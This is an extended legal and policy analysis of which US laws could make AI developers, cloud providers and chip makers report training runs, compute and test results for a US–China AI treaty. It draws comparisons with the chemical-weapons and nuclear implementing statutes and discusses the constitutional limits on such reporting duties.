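The Defense Production Act gives the president the broadest power to obtain the data. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) entitles the president to obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. The president can demand reports, tell companies which records to keep, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Because the power covers cloud providers and chip makers as well as developers, the president could use it to compile national data that no single developer can vouch for.

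If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish it for contempt if it disobeys. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute, but its executives have reason to worry about prison. A company does not have to hand over its original records if it supplies a sworn copy or agrees with the government on a statement of what they contain. An agreed statement might suit a workload log, which a developer would be very reluctant to copy.

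The power covers only information that is necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. Since 2003, this has expressly included studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

### The reporting rule of 2024

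President Biden applied section 705 to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful "dual-use" models report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register 2024).

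The proposal would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

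Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster whose chips were networked at 300 gigabits a second or faster. The cluster threshold was too high to cover every cluster that could train a reportable model. Reaching it would take about 100,000 H100 chips, but half that number could finish a 10^26 run in 58 days. The developer would still have had to report the run, but the government would have had no separate report from the cloud provider to compare with it. The model threshold would also have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. The bureau did expect to update the thresholds as technology advanced, which an agency can do faster than Congress can amend a statute.

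The proposal would have given a commission several of the data fields it needs, including cluster locations, training plans and safety test results. It did not cover how a developer divides its compute between research and customers, so a commission could not have used the data to check compliance with a cap on capability research.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but did not affect section 705. A separate 2012 order gives the bureau its survey authority, so it could send developers another survey without waiting for a new rule. It still surveys other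 industries, and in November 2026 it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to a release carried by Newsroom America.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Section 705 was in force at the start of December 2026, but most of the Act, including this section, is due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Most of the Act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). Congress revived them until 30 January 2026 and then, in the annual defence bill, until 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending law signed on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) moved the expiry date to 11 December (Congressional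 Record, 2026). A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

If the Act lapsed, lawyers could disagree about whether section 705 would lapse with it. The section entitles the president to collect information while the Act "is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which suggests that the power would last until late 2028. But the provision that sets the Act's expiry date exempts only a few sections, including the one that protects some industry agreements from antitrust law. Section 705 is not among them, so it could expire with the rest of the Act. A company that did not want to answer a survey would have good reason to test the question in court.

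Even the generous reading is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last ten years, because the other party would be relying on Congress to renew a defence-industry law on time, which it failed to do as recently as 2025.

### From a defence survey to a treaty declaration

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2015 rule that surveys under section 705 collect detailed information on the health and competitiveness of American industry to assess whether it can support the national defence. Verifying a treaty is a different purpose. The Act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, military and infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", but does not mention arms control.

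The 2024 proposal shows how far officials were willing to stretch the definition. The bureau reasoned that arms makers would build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and safe from hackers. It also wanted to know about the models' dangerous capabilities, because adversaries might use such models to develop weapons. An administration could similarly argue that it has to know about large training runs and clusters because a limit on AI would change what industry can supply to the military. That argument seems reasonable for FLOP totals and chip locations, but it is weak for the hash of a model sold to consumers, and weaker still if officials say openly that they want the data for a commission.

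Reusing data that the bureau already collected for a genuine industry study is easier to defend. The confidentiality clause, section 705(d), restricts publishing and disclosing information but not what the government uses it for. US officials could therefore check a planned US declaration against a developer's survey answers, and correct the declaration if the two differed.

The clause does not define disclosure, so it is less clear whether the bureau could send the answers to the State Department, which would presumably lead the delegation. An earlier version of the Act had a stricter rule for data collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency. That rule barred disclosure "to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed it in 1992. Its wording suggests that Congress spelled out a ban on sharing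 between agencies when it wanted one, which makes sharing under the present clause easier to defend.

Giving the answers to China would certainly be disclosure. Under section 705(d), the government may not disclose information that a company has asked it to keep confidential, or that the president considers confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information* treats every survey response as confidential and gives the decision on release to Commerce's Under Secretary for Industry and Security. The government could therefore lawfully give a developer's figures to China if the Under Secretary approved their release.

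The official would need a reason to release the data, and the best one is reciprocity. China will declare its training runs only if the United States declares its own, so withholding the American figures would leave the Pentagon knowing less about Chinese AI. That is a respectable argument, but a court would be applying the clause to a purpose that Congress probably never considered. Developers would have more practical objections. The clause does not require the government to warn a company before releasing its data, or restrict what a foreign recipient does with it. Anyone who wilfully breaks the clause faces up to a year in prison, but an American prosecutor could hardly enforce that against an official in Beijing who passed the figures to a Chinese developer.

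### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences, records and reports for goods and technology leaving the country, and for some activities of Americans abroad. An exporter applying for a licence to ship AI chips has to identify the buyer, the quantity and the intended use, which is close to what a commission would want to know about chips delivered to each site abroad. But a chip that goes from an American distributor to an American developer's data center in Texas needs no export licence, so export licence records are nearly useless for the United States, which has the most AI compute.

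A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends these controls to remote access. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips in other countries. To know whether it needs a licence, a supplier presumably has to find out who the data center's customers are and how much compute they use. Those facts concern Chinese training runs, so they would help the United States more in checking China's declaration than in writing its own. American officials could use them to raise a question in the commission, as they once did with satellite pictures.

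The 2018 Act's confidentiality provision keeps licence applications and related information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. It does not settle whether a delegation could show a licence file to another government in private. Giving a foreign official a technical description can also count as an export. A FLOP total is unlikely to be controlled technology, but notes on how a developer trained its model might be.

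Emergency powers similarly require a foreign connection. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad can regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and can require anyone to report on them under oath. The Commerce Department relied on this Act in January 2024 when it proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule would have covered a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, but not Anthropic training Claude there.

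American developers have foreign investors and customers, but using those links to demand details of a developer's whole research budget would turn the 1977 Act, a law about foreign dealings, into a general power over domestic business. The developer would almost certainly sue. The Act also has no confidentiality clause like section 705(d). The main protection would be the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. An administration would need that authority before showing the reports to another state.

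### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is the federal agency most visibly compelling AI developers to provide information. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

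These demands could produce material useful to a commission, especially when an incident raises doubts about an earlier test. But the agency investigates unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading customers about a model's safety, so it would find little to investigate in a training run that no customer has heard of. The agency can also order companies to file reports for general studies without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used that power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships, which include large contracts for compute. Such a study could show how much compute a developer had bought, but only once and only for the companies that received an order.

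The U.S. SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission give confidential investigative material to a foreign law enforcement body that certifies it will keep the material confidential and use it only for official law enforcement. The foreign case must involve fraud, deception or similar practices, so a delegation checking a limit on training runs would not qualify. The Act does show that Congress can write a provision naming the foreign recipient, the permitted use and the promise the recipient must give. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has no comparable provision.

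### The June 2026 orders and voluntary testing

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University, describes them as placing AI safety within a national security framework. They promote evaluations of the most advanced models and close cooperation between government and companies. Xiao mentions no new reporting duty for developers. A president can order agencies to use their existing powers in particular ways, but needs a statute to compel a private company. Biden's order relied on section 705, and a successor order would need that section or another law.

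When the government does not compel disclosure, it relies on voluntary agreements with companies. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements are the most direct way for the government to get test results, and they could also cover hashes and the compute allowed per task if the companies agreed. However, the government can learn only what a company is willing to show, and the company can stop sharing.

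The agreements also provide the closest example of sharing data with another government. In announcing them, the institute said it planned to give the companies safety feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The companies' consent made this fairly simple, but Britain is also an ally with its own testing body. A developer willing to let British officials study its model might refuse to let Chinese officials see even the score.

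An administration could put more pressure on developers through government contracts. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares ways to raise security standards at AI companies. One is to let developers sell AI to federal agencies only if they meet set standards, including a duty to report incidents. The White House budget office could do this through purchasing policy, but the conditions would bind only companies that chose to sell to the government. Mitch and colleagues assume that Congress would create a regime covering every high-risk developer through new legislation. Their study is about the theft of models, but full coverage matters even more for a treaty, because a single large undeclared training run could put the whole country in breach.

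### California and New York

The two most important state laws require developers to disclose information, much of it publicly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report when they release such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security.

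A published report doesn't need to be transferred, since a Chinese official can read it as easily as a Californian can. It is also the least sensitive part of the data. The law bases a developer's duties on a FLOP total but doesn't require the developer to publish that total, and it requires no report for a model below 10^26 FLOP, however capable the model is.

Developers send the unpublished part to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Few other American laws cover models before release. The office can pass incident reports to the federal government, which is useful if a commission asks about an accident. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, and a federal official who obtained a report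 would still need federal authority to share it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its duties begin in January 2027. The two states could supply early warnings about incidents, but they do not collect the data a treaty on compute would need. They require little information from cloud providers and chip makers. A federal law could also override both statutes.

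### The gaps for each field

Section 705 is the only existing power that could plausibly be used to collect most of the essential fields nationwide. An administration could use it to survey developers, cloud providers and chip makers, provided it could tie the questions to a study of the defence industry. The table shows the best available source for each field and what would still be missing.

| Field | Best existing source | What is missing |
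|---|---|---|
| Hash of each tested and released model | Voluntary testing agreements | A duty on developers and cloud hosts to supply it |
| Name of test, tester, compute allowed, safeguards on or off | Voluntary agreements; California's public reports | A duty to report the compute allowed and the state of the safeguards |
| Chips delivered and installed, by site | Section 705; export licences for chips abroad | A current reporting rule for chips inside the United States |
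| Total compute and share in each category | Section 705 | A current rule, agreed categories and a clear link to the defence industry |
| Test result against the agreed standard | Voluntary agreements; section 705 | An agreed standard and a duty to take the test |
| Total FLOP of a run and the stages included | Section 705 | A rule in force, with a threshold low enough to catch efficient developers |
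| Dates of a run, of testing and of first internal use | Section 705; California's public reports for the release date | Notice before a run begins and when internal use starts |
| Workload log, parameter and token counts | Inspection under section 705 | Any right of entry for foreign or treaty inspectors |

The government would also need a lawful way to give the other party the data in every unpublished field. It would have to find that secrecy harms the national defence if it obtained the data under section 705, or get the company's consent if it obtained the data under a voluntary agreement. A dedicated treaty statute could replace both requirements with a rule that companies know in advance.

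Until Congress passes a law requiring disclosure, consent is the more practical basis for a trial exchange. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published figures that they once kept secret, and they might agree to let an American delegation present a few more if Chinese developers did the same. A trial could show whether the forms and calculations work, but not whether the United States had declared every large run, because a company hiding one would decline to take part.

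## Writing a US statute for treaty disclosure

A developer can legally decline to join a trial exchange. To bind developers, Congress would have to pass an implementing statute, a domestic law that turns a state's treaty duty into duties for companies and individuals. Congress has done this for chemical plants and civil nuclear sites. The chemical statute is the better model for AI because much of it deals with what happens when a foreign inspector leaks an American trade secret.

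### Why a president's signature is not enough

A president can promise another government that American developers will report their training runs, but the promise binds the United States, not companies such as OpenAI. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, sentenced to death in Texas for murder, was one of 51 Mexicans whom American officials had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The International Court of Justice held that all 51 were entitled to a review of their cases, and President George W. Bush said that state courts would give effect to the decision. The Texas court refused, and the Supreme Court upheld that refusal.

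The Court held that a treaty becomes binding domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the Senate approves it on that basis. The UN Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" was not enough, because the Court read it as a promise of later action by the political branches. A clause in which each party undertakes to declare its training runs would probably not be self-executing either. The president could not make that clause binding domestic law by order, since only Congress can turn such a promise into law. The Court left presidents free to comply by other lawful means, which for AI would mean using section 705, though it is uncertain whether that section fits this purpose.

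Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty that addresses developers directly. It would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and it would still lack criminal penalties, because lawyers generally accept that only Congress can create a federal crime. *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014), published on the legal commentary site Verdict, explains that Congress had to legislate for the Chemical Weapons Convention because it was not self-executing.

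An executive agreement, which a president makes without the Senate's consent, is weaker still. Presidents have used such agreements to settle private claims against foreign governments, but in *Medellin* the Supreme Court treated this as a narrow practice that Congress had long known about and never questioned. Presidents have no comparable history of ordering companies to give commercial secrets to a foreign state. An administration could instead ask Congress to approve the agreement and create the reporting duties in a single act, by simple majorities, as Congress has done with trade agreements.

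### How far the treaty power reaches

A developer might also argue that Congress has no power to pass such a statute. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds. After lower courts struck down a federal law protecting the birds, the government made a treaty with Great Britain to protect birds in the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri's lawyers warned that upholding the new law would let the president and the Senate use treaties to take over any power of the states. The Court upheld it. Justice Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, a statute that is a necessary and proper means of carrying it out is valid too.

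Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, revived the argument in 2014. She had spread toxic chemicals on the car door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover, whose thumb was slightly burned. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received six years in prison. All nine Justices voted to overturn the conviction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, the majority did so by reading the statute narrowly, because Congress had given no clear sign that it meant to reach local crimes. Holmes's rule survived because few Justices would have gone further. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* counts only three who would have enforced limits on the treaty power itself, and two who would have cut back Congress's power to implement treaties.

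An AI statute would be less exposed to constitutional challenge than the chemical weapons statute. Training a large model is a commercial activity that draws on a national market in chips, power and data, so Congress could rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce even if the Supreme Court abandoned Holmes's rule. The Commerce Clause was not before the Court in *Bond*. The more useful lesson of *Bond* is to define terms narrowly. The statute defined a chemical weapon so broadly that the appeals court said it turned every kitchen cupboard in America into a potential chemical weapons cache. A duty on "any person who trains an AI model" would also be too broad, because it would cover students. A threshold in FLOP or chips would avoid this problem.

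### The chemical weapons act of 1998

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, and it took effect five days later. Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* until 21 October 1998, near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages. For almost eighteen months, the United States had to submit declarations about its chemical industry but had no dedicated law for collecting the information. The Congressional Research Service attributes the compromises in the Senate to the need to protect American companies during international inspections. An AI developer can release several generations of models in eighteen months. An AI agreement could avoid a similar gap by taking effect only when each party has its statute in force.

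The act makes the State Department the national authority, which deals with the other parties and with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). State coordinates with Commerce, Defense, Energy and Justice. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that surveyed AI developers in 2024, issues the rules for private industry.

Anyone who makes, processes, consumes, imports or exports a covered chemical, or proposes to, must keep records and file reports. Officials may ask only for the minimum information the OPCW needs, and they should avoid asking for what another law already requires. The convention ranks chemicals in three schedules by the danger they pose. The act exempts a mixture from routine reports and inspections if it contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical.

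A routine inspection begins when the OPCW notifies the government, which must tell the owner within six hours or as soon as possible after that. The government must then ask for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials apply to a judge for an administrative warrant. They must show, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the plant has a duty to report, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. If they do, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. A challenge inspection, which one party demands because it suspects a breach, is harder to force on an unwilling owner because it requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

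The act protects the company in smaller ways too. An FBI agent accompanies each team, but staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Samples may not go to a foreign laboratory. Inspectors may not look at pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the convention requires it. A site can also have a facility agreement with the OPCW that lists which computers, records and areas are and are not open to inspection. The company may help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them.

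Two of these protections could put the United States in breach of the convention. In *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, Stockton (1992) advised against requiring warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants, because a judge could cause a breach by refusing one. Congress required them anyway. Section 307 also lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection. China could reasonably write the same clause into its own AI law and then refuse American requests to see a Chinese data center whenever it decided that a visit might threaten its security.

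The act's penalties suit a chemical plant better than an AI developer. As passed, it sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day for obstructing an inspection and up to $5,000 for failing to keep a record or file a report. A knowing violation can also bring a year in prison. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $25,000 on compute about every 44 seconds.

### Who may see a company's data

Section 404 lists who may receive a company's data, which section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not do. It first exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone can request federal records. The exceptions follow:

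- Officials must give the information to the OPCW or to other parties where the convention provides for it.
- A congressional committee with jurisdiction can have it if the chair or the senior minority member asks in writing, but members and staff may not pass it on except as the law allows.
- Other federal agencies can have it to enforce the act "or any other law".

The government can also publish information when it decides that doing so is in the national interest. It normally has to give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects. An official who knowingly discloses protected information without authority faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under section 705.

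The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Confidential Business Information* rules put this into practice. The bureau has already marked which boxes on its forms hold confidential information, including almost everything on the forms for the most dangerous chemicals. To protect anything else in a declaration, a company must identify the item in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would hurt the company competitively. During an inspection, the American escorts may cover or remove confidential material that the inspectors do not need. The government's policy is to send facility information to the OPCW under the middle of the OPCW's three levels of protection. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret for five years after they leave the job. However, the OPCW can pass some declared data to other parties that ask for it.

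Developers would have two complaints about this section. First, the notice period applies to publication at home but not to transfers abroad, so a company has no right to a warning before its figures go to another government. Second, the exception for "any other law" is very wide. Congress kept safety and environmental inspectors out of the plant but allowed their agencies to receive the evidence afterwards. Stockton had recommended keeping evidence from inspections out of later prosecutions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both answering demands from the Federal Trade Commission, and they would expect the commission to obtain a treaty report on a failed safety test.

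### Paying for a leaked secret

If a chemical company opens its plant to OPCW inspectors and later finds its secret process in use at a foreign competitor, it can claim compensation from the United States under section 103 of the 1998 act. The act treats the inspectors' actions as actions of the US government for a public purpose. That brings the case under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

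The company must notify the national authority that it intends to sue, then wait at least a year. During that year, the government must pursue the diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. The company can then file in the Court of Federal Claims, a court in Washington that hears money claims against the government, or, for claims of up to $10,000, in an ordinary federal court. The United States may not plead sovereign immunity, the rule that a government cannot be sued without its consent.

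At trial, the company must first make a prima facie case (one strong enough to win if unanswered) that an OPCW official or inspector caused someone to divulge or take its proprietary information without authorization. The court weighs the information's value and significance, how available it was, whether it rested on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. If the company succeeds, the burden shifts to the government to disprove the claim.

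Shifting the burden of proof to the government is a large concession. A company cannot search an inspector's laptop or question officials in a foreign ministry, so most claims would otherwise fail for lack of proof. After the shift, the government has to show that the inspector did not leak, usually without access to that evidence either, so taxpayers pay for claims in doubtful cases.

The act then uses sanctions to try to recover the money. The United States must impose sanctions for at least ten years on a foreign person whose acts made the United States liable, and on any foreign person or company that knowingly helped to divulge the secret. They lose access to American arms, controlled technology and bank loans, and the president must take steps to block their assets. A government that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak loses American arms, bank credit and most aid for at least five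 years, and its airlines may not land in the United States except in an emergency. The president can waive the sanctions on a government for national security reasons, and full compensation can end the sanctions on a person or a government. A separate section bars leakers from the country, as well as the officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in a leak, and their spouses and minor children.

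These sanctions would arrive late. The sanctions on persons require a court to have held the United States liable, and those on governments seem to require the same judgment, because their clause refers back to the same persons. After a year's notice and a trial, a method stolen from an AI developer would probably be obsolete. The listed sanctions are also poorly suited to China. The United States already sells China no arms and gives it little aid, so much of the list would change nothing. But grounding China's state-owned airlines would damage both economies so much that a president would be tempted to use the waiver.

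### The nuclear act of 2006

Eight years after the chemical act, Congress passed a much lighter statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The statute, Title II of *109th Congress Public Law 401*, implements the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access than its standard safeguards do. The United States signed the protocol in June 1998, but President Bush did not assign the work of implementing it to federal agencies until February 2008, in an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

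| | Chemical act, 1998 | Nuclear act, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry if the owner refuses | Administrative warrant for routine inspections, criminal warrant for challenge inspections | Administrative warrant; none at two hours' notice or less, if the Fourth Amendment allows |
| Research data | Closed unless the convention requires access | Closed unless the protocol requires access |
| Freedom of Information requests | Exemption for confidential business information, with a national interest override | Exemption for everything collected, with no override |
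| Compensation for leaks | Special claims procedure and sanctions | None |
| Maximum penalties for obstruction | $25,000 a day; one year in prison | $25,000 a day; five years in prison |
| Maximum penalties for record and reporting failures | $5,000; one year in prison | $25,000; five years in prison |
| Security exception | President may deny any inspection | No data or inspections for matters of direct national security significance |

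Congress could leave compensation out of the 2006 act because the agency would see less than inspectors do under the chemical act. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepted the protocol voluntarily and kept the right to exclude anything of direct significance to its security. The 2006 act bars officials from providing such information about sites associated with the Defense or Energy departments. The chemical act permits more disclosure and provides for compensation if confidential information leaks.

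An AI agreement would lose much of its value if it used the nuclear exclusion. The protocol exists mainly to catch secret weapons programs in countries that have promised not to have one, so what the United States withholds matters little. In an agreement between the two leading AI powers, a large training run in a military data center may be exactly what the other side fears. A developer could also avoid declaring a commercial run by moving it to a site that does some defense work. The nuclear act's short-notice rule is more useful because computer records are easy to alter, but Congress left the courts to decide when short notice is constitutional.

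### Searches of a developer's records

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would rarely prevent a statute from requiring a declaration. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could demand reports from a company if the commission had authority to ask, the demand was not too vague and the information was relevant. Inspections raise a harder problem, because to check a cap on capability research, someone has to read the workload log on the developer's premises or its servers.

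In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but it allowed an agency to get a warrant without evidence of a violation if it has chosen the site under a general plan with neutral criteria. The chemical and nuclear acts follow this approach in their administrative warrants.

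The government can inspect businesses without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. The Court asked whether the government had a substantial interest, whether inspections without warrants were necessary to the regulatory scheme, and whether the statute limited inspectors enough to substitute for a warrant. Stockton thought the chemical act could create such a scheme for plants with the more dangerous chemicals. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, although they need licences and pay special taxes. The owner of any other business must have a chance to object before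 a neutral decision-maker.

The government's best argument for treating AI as a fifth closely regulated industry is that the Court in *Patel* gave weight to danger. The Court said that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, whereas leading AI developers have told governments for years that their models might help to make weapons or escape human control. A developer would reply that the exception depends on a history of close regulation. Washington doesn't license AI models, and a firm that entered the business in 2021 could not have expected police to inspect its servers. The developer's argument is probably stronger, at least until a licensing law is in place. But the statute doesn't need the exception. So few American developers are above a threshold that the government could plan to inspect all of them every year. A plan that covers every developer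 is neutral, so a judge could issue warrants on that basis. To prevent tampering while a company objects, the law could require a cloud provider or auditor to hold a locked copy of the log.

Inspections on suspicion are more doubtful. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that the government would probably be unable to meet the constitutional standard for a warrant when another country made the accusation. They were writing about an earlier bill, and they also considered its ban on court injunctions against inspections unconstitutional. The act as Congress passed it requires probable cause, and anyone facing a search can challenge the act in court. This answers most of their legal objection, but a practical problem remains. To have an AI developer such as Google inspected, China would have to give an American judge enough evidence to suspect a crime there,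 and its best evidence might come from spying that it would never admit to.

Consent could remove the need for a warrant in some cases. Stockton suggested making federal contractors waive their rights to the extent that the waiver served a national security purpose. In 1998 Congress instead forbade officials to require any waiver as a condition of a contract. An AI statute could drop that ban and let officials require waivers from developers that sell to the federal government, as several of the largest do. A company without federal contracts could still insist on a warrant.

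### Trade secrets and compelled speech

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get permission to sell pesticides, and the law let the agency publish some of the data and use the data when considering rivals' applications. For data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, the Supreme Court held that violating the guarantee would be a taking. It found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

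An AI statute could give the same warning, as Stockton recommended for chemicals. A developer would answer that it gets nothing in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to hand over, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special government benefit. And in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report their ingredients to the state, which could publish them. A developer could add that its loss would be worse than Monsanto's, since its information would go to a government with its own AI industry to promote.

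These arguments support compensation much better than they support stopping the exchange. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property if it pays, and in *Monsanto* the Court would not block disclosure when the company could sue for compensation later. The government could also argue that a secret remains a secret as long as everyone who receives it keeps it. That argument is reasonably convincing for a FLOP total shared in a closed commission, but much less so for a workload log, because an official who reads it can't forget how the developer trains its models. The statute could strengthen the government's position by requiring a licence for runs above the threshold and making reporting a condition of the licence, which would then resemble Monsanto's permission to sell. Developers would probably dislike a licence more than the reports.

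The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to state plain facts, following *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. They are stricter about compelled opinions, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A disclosure rule can violate the First Amendment even if the filings are meant to be confidential. California once required charities to give it the names of major donors in confidence, then accidentally put many of them online. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2021 because it could deter people from supporting a cause.

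A First Amendment challenge to reporting a training run's total FLOP would probably fail, because the figure reveals no opinions or political associations. Reporting requirements that call for judgment are more open to challenge. Capability research, for example, has no precise definition, so a developer could claim that the government was forcing it to endorse a contested view of which work is dangerous. It would be safer to have developers report chip-hours for each activity on a list of described activities and have the government total them by category. It would also be safer to require test scores without requiring the company to call its model safe.

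### Clauses for an AI version

The statute should require developers, cloud providers and chip makers to report separately, because each holds records that can expose errors in the others' reports. Congress would set the initial thresholds and let an agency lower them by regulation. The commission should not be able to change American law directly. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had made after ratification, partly because of doubts about letting an international body write binding US rules. If the commission lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the agency would have to adopt the new threshold before companies had to comply.

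An AI statute should reverse the chemical act's default on research data. Inspectors can usually check what a chemical plant produces without reading its laboratory notebooks, but the log of experiments is the main evidence of whether a developer is complying with a cap on capability research. The statute should open the log for that purpose and specify who may read it, while keeping model weights, training code and customer conversations closed.

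The transfer clause should name the recipients and the permitted uses, as the U.S. SAFE WEB Act does for fraud investigations. Each company should see its figures before they leave the country and have a few days to correct them or object. Other American agencies should be able to use a treaty report only to prosecute a false declaration or deal with an immediate danger. Otherwise companies would write every report as a legal defence, and the commission would learn less.

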